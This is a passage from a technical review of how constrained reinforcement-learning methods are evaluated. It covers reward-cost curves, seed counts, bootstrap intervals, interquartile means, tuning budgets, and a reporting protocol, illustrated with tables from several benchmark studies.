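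### Reward-cost curves over several limits

Researchers apply all these rules to a method at one setting. To evaluate it over a range, they train it separately with several cost limits, then plot a curve of the final policies' rewards against their costs.

In an invented example, method A gets rewards of 40, 60 and 65 at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and method B gets 50, 55 and 57. B is better at 15, and A is better at 25 and 35. Testing only at a limit of 25 would show that A is better, but not that B is the better choice for an application with a stricter limit of 15.

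In Tomilin and colleagues' sweep over these three limits, PPO-Lagrangian adapted to each limit in every environment, and its reward fell most steeply at the strictest one. The sweep tested only PPO-Lagrangian, so it can't show whether the ranking of methods changes with the limit.

A full comparison would be feasible in CRAX. Testing seven constrained methods on eight tasks, with three limits and ten seeds, would require 1,680 training runs. A PPO run on Reach takes 13 minutes on one H100 processor, so at that speed all the runs would take about 15 days.

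The horizontal axis should show the measured cost, not the limit used in training. In CRAX's off-policy experiments on the Ant velocity task, with a limit of 25, SAC-Lagrangian had a cost of 0.4, while PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowed cost. Plotting both at 25 would make SAC-Lagrangian look like a poor method for that limit. Plotted at its measured cost, it might look like a good method for a much stricter limit.

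Varying settings other than the limit can also produce a curve. Spoor and colleagues used a range of fixed multipliers for their λ-profiles. Wagner and colleagues varied SB-TRPO's *safety bias*, the fraction of the largest possible cost reduction that each update must achieve. As the safety bias rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the final policies moved along a nearly straight line from higher reward to higher safety. Most of the other methods fell below this line or had negative rewards.

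That comparison is uneven because it shows a whole curve for SB-TRPO but only single points for the other methods, which were all trained with a limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues partly address this by also running the other methods with a limit of 15. On the velocity tasks and Car Circle, these methods became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe. Two limits are too few to draw a curve, but the results make it less likely that a badly chosen limit explains all of SB-TRPO's advantage.

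Curves often cross, so there may be no single best method. Averaging the reward over the range of limits gives a single winner, but the winner then depends on which limits the researchers included. In the invented example, A averages 55 and B averages 54, but without the limit of 35, B leads by 52.5 to 50. A curve of final policies also leaves out everything that happened during training.

### Reporting the measures side by side

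No ranking rule makes up for a missing measurement, so a comparison should show five things for each method before combining any of them: reward, test cost, violations during training, stability and critic error. Belouadah and colleagues' results on the HalfCheetah velocity task come close:

| Method | Return | Final cost | Epochs over the limit | Time to safety, in epochs | Critic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
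| CSPO | 2,008 | 15.5 | 40 | 8.2 | not reported |
| APPO | 1,771 | 23.1 | 84 | 3.2 | not reported |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,841 | 24.6 | 110 | 26.3 | not reported |
| PID variant | 2,798 | 24.2 | 118 | 9.3 | not reported |

All four methods end within the cost limit of 25. The PID variant has the highest return, CSPO exceeds the limit least often and has the lowest final cost, and APPO recovers fastest. The PID variant also spends the most epochs over the limit, but a table with only return and final cost would omit this and make it look like an easy choice. Without a measure of how accurate the PID variant's cost estimates were, readers can't tell whether its final cost was partly luck.

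Final cost also means different things in different papers. Belouadah and colleagues average it over the last 100 training epochs, and Wagner and colleagues over the last 50 training episodes. Tomilin and colleagues refer to 128 evaluation episodes in their main text, but say in an appendix that the reported values come from training rollouts. Whether the values come from evaluation or training matters mainly for off-policy methods that explore with a separate policy.

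The next table shows which measures eight studies report. A dash means the main results include nothing for that measure beyond ordinary learning curves.

| Study | Reward | Final or test cost | Violations in training | Stability | Critic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomilin and colleagues | yes | yes | cumulative violation, for four methods on Level 1 | – | – |
| Belouadah and colleagues | yes | yes, from training | violation frequency | time to safety, reward preservation | – |
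| Papadopoulos and Vouros | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Girstl and colleagues | yes | yes | goals reached safely and in total | – | – |
| Wagner and colleagues | yes | yes, from training | – | – | – |
| Spoor and colleagues | yes | yes | share of steps over the limit after first meeting it | plots of the multiplier | – |
| Li and colleagues, on COX-Q | yes | yes | training cost, unsafe events | – | estimation bias |
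| Gao and colleagues | yes | curves only | – | – | estimation bias |

None of the eight studies reports every measure in the table. Two measure critic error and two others measure stability separately, but none does both. The studies therefore can't show whether methods with more accurate cost estimates also oscillate less or recover faster.

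## Seeds, tuning and repeat evaluations

Even a study that reported all five measures could rank two methods by luck. Chance enters a result in three places:

- The *training seed* sets the network's starting weights and the agent's random actions, so two runs of one method learn different policies.
- The *evaluation episodes* are only a sample, and the same policy has a different average cost on a different sample.
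- The *checkpoint* is the saved version of the policy that researchers test. Cost can swing within a run, so a slightly earlier checkpoint may score very differently.

Seeds, tuning and repeat evaluations all affected the results in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). The method extends PPO-Lagrangian with feedback from CLIP, a pretrained network that scores how well an image matches a sentence. CLIP compares images of the car with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving, and the agent earns a small bonus for matching the safe ones.

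On a hard racing task with a cost limit of 25, the same three policies trained with one version of this method had an average cost of 39.6 over one set of 50 episodes each and 22.6 over another. The first result is far over the limit and the second is within it, although the policies were deterministic and only the episodes differed. The choice of checkpoint mattered as much, since a PPO-Lagrangian baseline had a training cost of 20.9 in its final epoch but 41.4 over its last ten epochs.

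More evaluation episodes can't make up for too few training runs. With n runs and m test episodes per run, the typical error of the average cost (its standard error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{n\,m}},$$

where σ_seed is the standard deviation between the true average costs of different runs, and σ_episode is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Here are some results for invented values of 12 and 40:

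| Runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 4.2 |

With only three training runs, testing on a hundred times as many episodes barely improves the estimate of a method's performance. Ten runs tested on 15 episodes each give a much better estimate than three runs with the same total of 150 episodes, although training ten takes more compute. Extra episodes also don't remove the variation between checkpoints, but averaging over several late checkpoints reduces it.

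### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

A *95% confidence interval* is a range from a procedure that would contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. For n runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where t is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.1 for 20. The half-width is therefore 9.0 standard deviations with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.5 with 20.

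Suppose five runs end with returns of 56, 58, 60, 62 and 64. The mean is 60, with an interval of ±3.9. If the first run fails and ends at 6 instead, the mean drops to 50 and the interval widens to ±30.7. Its upper end is about 81, far above the best run, because the formula assumes results are roughly normally distributed.

The *bootstrap* doesn't need that assumption. It draws five values at random from the five results, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. After thousands of such draws, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. In the example with the failed run, this interval goes from about 28 to 62.

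The bootstrap has to resample whole training runs, because episodes from one policy tend to resemble each other. Tetteh and Fleming do this in MetaDrive, where they measure the *catastrophe rate*, the share of test episodes with a cost above 100, four times the limit. In the Hard setting, it was 31.6% for PPO-Lagrangian and 19.4% with CLIP, based on ten runs of 50 episodes for each method. Their interval for the difference is −21.8 to −3.2 percentage points. Treating all 500 episodes per method as independent would give about −17.5 to −6.9, little more than half as wide. That interval would be far too narrow, since the rates of the ten PPO-Lagrangian runs ranged from 14% to 60%.

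A bootstrap also can't account for a kind of failure that none of the runs had. If one run in ten fails, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all succeed and a 59% chance that five will.

### The interquartile mean

The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. With five runs, common software drops one run at each end. In the example above, the remaining runs have returns of 58, 60 and 62, so the interquartile mean is 60. The first run's failure lowered the ordinary mean from 60 to 50 but did not change the interquartile mean.

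The interquartile mean is useful for comparing typical returns because one odd run can't determine the ranking. Belouadah and colleagues use it for both return and cost, with five seeds per method.

The interquartile mean is much harder to justify for cost. Suppose five runs have final costs of 20, 22, 23, 24 and 211. The interquartile mean is 23, which is within a limit of 25, while the mean is 60. A team that trains one policy and deploys it has a one-in-five chance of getting the dangerous one, but a team that trains five and tests each before use can discard it. The interquartile mean is a more reasonable summary for the second team. Either team may read a benchmark, so it should at least report the worst run and the share of runs within the limit.

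Trimming return and cost separately may also drop different runs for each, so the reported return and cost may describe different policies.

The bootstrap interval can still reveal a failed run that the interquartile mean hides. For the five returns in the example, the interval goes from about 23 to 63 because some resamples include the failed run two or more times. Reporting the interval with a single ± would hide that it is lopsided. On the Swimmer task, Belouadah and colleagues report a cost of 4.8 ± 5.1 for CSPO, a range that extends below zero even though costs can't be negative.

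### How many seeds are enough

Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly confidence intervals narrow in CRAX. They trained all eight baselines with 20 seeds on each of the eight Level 1 tasks, for 500 million steps per run. They divided the half-width of each 95% interval by the mean and averaged the results over methods and over reward and cost.

Averaged over tasks, the half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. It shrank only slowly beyond five seeds, and the main experiments used ten.

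Ten seeds are enough for some tasks but not others. With ten seeds, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. It stayed near 30% on the hardest tasks even with 20 seeds, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to agents that occasionally fail to learn a useful policy. Doubling the seeds should have narrowed the interval by about a third if the spread between runs had stayed the same, so the later seeds may have included more failures.

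On Point Push and Reacher Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Researchers could not have known this from those three runs alone, so a narrow interval from three runs is weak evidence that a task needs only three.

Spider Lift's 382% with two seeds is hard to interpret because some methods earn almost no reward there, and dividing by a mean near zero makes even small differences look large. Even 5% can be too wide for a strict cut-off. At a cost of 25, it is 1.25 units, so ten seeds couldn't reliably separate the costs of 24.9 and 25.1 that decided the winner on Level 1 of Point Goal.

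### What tuning can do to a ranking

CRAX took its general settings from a library whose defaults suited walking tasks without constraints. Tomilin and colleagues later varied these settings one at a time, with three seeds each, on Level 1 of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach.

The most striking result came from PPO's clipping parameter ε. At ε = 0.3, PPO gains nothing from raising an action's probability from 0.20 to more than 0.26 in one update. At ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.22. The table shows the results on Point Push after 300 million steps:

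| Method | Reward, ε = 0.3 | Cost | Reward, ε = 0.1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 24.6 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PID variant | 31.4 | 25.2 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 25.3 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS doesn't use ε. With its default settings it earned 50.3, well ahead of the other three methods at ε = 0.3 and well behind them at ε = 0.1. Its win on this task in the main CRAX results therefore depended partly on the other methods' ε, a setting unrelated to safety.

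Comparing 81 with 50 is not fair either, because FOCOPS was still at its default settings. In a separate sweep, changing how strongly FOCOPS stays close to its previous policy raised its reward to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0. That leaves a gap of about 10 between the tuned methods, but the runs were not equally long, because the FOCOPS sweep ran for 500 million steps.

A jump of around 50 in all three methods is too large and consistent to be luck. The remaining gap of 10 could easily be luck, especially with three seeds on a task where three seeds had already given a falsely narrow interval. The sweeps also contain an accidental repeat of the main experiment, because they include each method's default settings at the full 500 million steps. The table compares the rewards from the two:

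| Method | Point Goal: 3 seeds | 10 seeds | Point Push: 3 seeds | 10 seeds | Reacher Reach: 3 seeds | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.5 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 26.6 | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| PID variant | 34.6 | 34.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| P3O | 34.5 | 33.6 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 64.3 | 120.7 | 149.4 |

The two experiments agree closely on Point Goal, but on Reacher Reach, P3O's reward differs between them by a factor of three. All four methods did worse on Reacher Reach in the sweep, which makes random variation between seeds alone a less likely explanation. The two experiments may also have differed in some unreported way.

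### Equal tuning effort

Equal tuning effort means testing the same number of settings for every method, on the same tasks, with the same seeds and training steps per setting. Researchers also have to choose each method's best setting by the same rule, such as the highest reward among settings whose cost is within the limit.

Trying more settings makes a method look better even if the settings make no difference. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 12 and each setting gets three seeds, so each average has a standard error of about 6.9. The best of ten equally good settings will appear about 10.7 points better than it is, on average, and the best of two about 3.9 points better. A method tuned over ten settings therefore gains almost 7 points by chance over a method tuned over two. Retraining the chosen settings with new seeds removes this advantage.

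Belouadah and colleagues set CSPO's correction strength separately for navigation and velocity tasks, but list only one configuration for each baseline. Setting PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier learning rate separately for each group of tasks would have made the comparison fairer.

General settings, such as ε and the policy's learning rate, affect how well an agent learns in general, while safety settings, such as the learning rate of λ, affect how it handles the constraint. Sweeping the two separately shows which kind of setting produced an improvement. If researchers tune both together for a new method but don't tune the baselines, the method can appear to have a better safety mechanism when it only learns better in general.

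In CRAX, the general settings usually affected reward more than the safety settings did. Lowering ε more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push, while adjusting the safety settings of P3O, FOCOPS and the Lagrangian methods changed reward by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Cost mostly stayed near the limit in both sweeps, though P3O's cost reached 49.8 on Reacher Reach with a low learning rate.

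Sauté was the exception. Whether it met the constraint depended on the discount factor it applied to its remaining safety budget. At 0.95, its cost was between 84 and 102 on the three tasks. At 0.999, it met the limit on all three, but its reward was negative on two of them.

Sweeping settings separately can miss interactions between them, because the best learning rate for λ at ε = 0.3 may not be the best at ε = 0.1. A sensible order is to tune the general settings, fix them, and then sweep the safety settings around the new values.

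### Unequal seeds and unmatched baselines

Tetteh and Fleming used three runs per method in MetaDrive's Easy setting, five in Medium and ten in Hard. They also trained a second set of five CLIP runs in each setting with the same effective configuration. The table gives the catastrophe rates:

| Setting | Runs per method | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP | With CLIP, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | 25.2% |
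| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | 27.6% |

The improvement in Hard is based on the most runs and the deterioration in Easy on the fewest, with three in each group. The bootstrap interval for Easy, 5.3 to 35.3 points, also excludes zero. A *permutation test* checks how often randomly relabelling the runs would give a difference at least as large. But six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the test's one-sided p-value for Easy can't be below 0.05. The evidence for the harm is therefore weaker than the evidence for the benefit, even though the measured harm is larger. The paper's abstract reports the result for Hard but not for Easy.

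The second set makes the benefit in Hard look less certain. On the four training seeds common to both sets, the catastrophe rate with CLIP was 23% in the first set and 34.5% in the second, compared with 30.5% for PPO-Lagrangian. The same seed evidently didn't reproduce the same run. Pooling all 15 CLIP runs gives a rate of about 22%, which reduces CLIP's advantage from 12.2 points to 9.5.

On the racing task, the result depends on the choice of baseline. One version of PPO-Lagrangian matched the CLIP method's number of policy updates and starting value of λ, and the other didn't:

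| Method | Runs | Update passes per epoch | Average test cost | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, matched | 2 | 40 | 10.7 | 2.0% |
| With CLIP | 5 | 40 | 22.1 | 6.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, unmatched | 3 | 10 | 108.6 | 22.7% |

The CLIP method looks five times safer than the unmatched baseline (p = 0.018), but its cost is twice that of the matched baseline. A significance test can show that two sets of runs differ, but not whether the new method or the number of updates caused the difference. Tetteh and Fleming treat the comparison as uninformative about safety, partly because none of the policies they checked completed even the first stage of the track.

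A bookkeeping error could have had an even larger effect. One run of another baseline had saved only its untrained starting policy, and including that run would have raised the baseline's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1.

### A short protocol

1. Fix the cost limit, the tolerance and the checkpoint rule before training. With a rule such as "average the last ten checkpoints", nobody can choose between 20.9 and 41.4 afterwards.

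2. Give every method the same tuning budget, and sweep general and safety settings separately. Then discard the tuning runs and train the chosen settings with new seeds.

3. Choose the number of seeds from measured variance. If costs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 12, an interval of ±5 needs about 25 runs and an interval of ±10 needs about nine. The pilot needs more than three runs, since three may agree by chance. Slow simulators make this expensive: 25 runs for each of two methods would take about 950 hours on Tetteh and Fleming's racing task, at 19 hours per run.

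4. Test every method on the same fresh episodes, and check that they really are fresh. Tetteh and Fleming requested MetaDrive scenarios 10,000 to 10,049, but the software mapped them to scenarios 0 to 49 of the training pool. Traffic also changed independently of the scenario number, and a reused simulator carried information from one episode to the next. Fixing the traffic and starting a new simulator for each episode made the tests repeatable, though the scenarios still came from the training pool.

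5. Show the return and cost of every run, including failures, and explain any exclusion. In MetaDrive's Hard setting, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Most of these episodes came from two of the ten CLIP runs, so part of the apparent safety gain may come from two cars that hardly drove.
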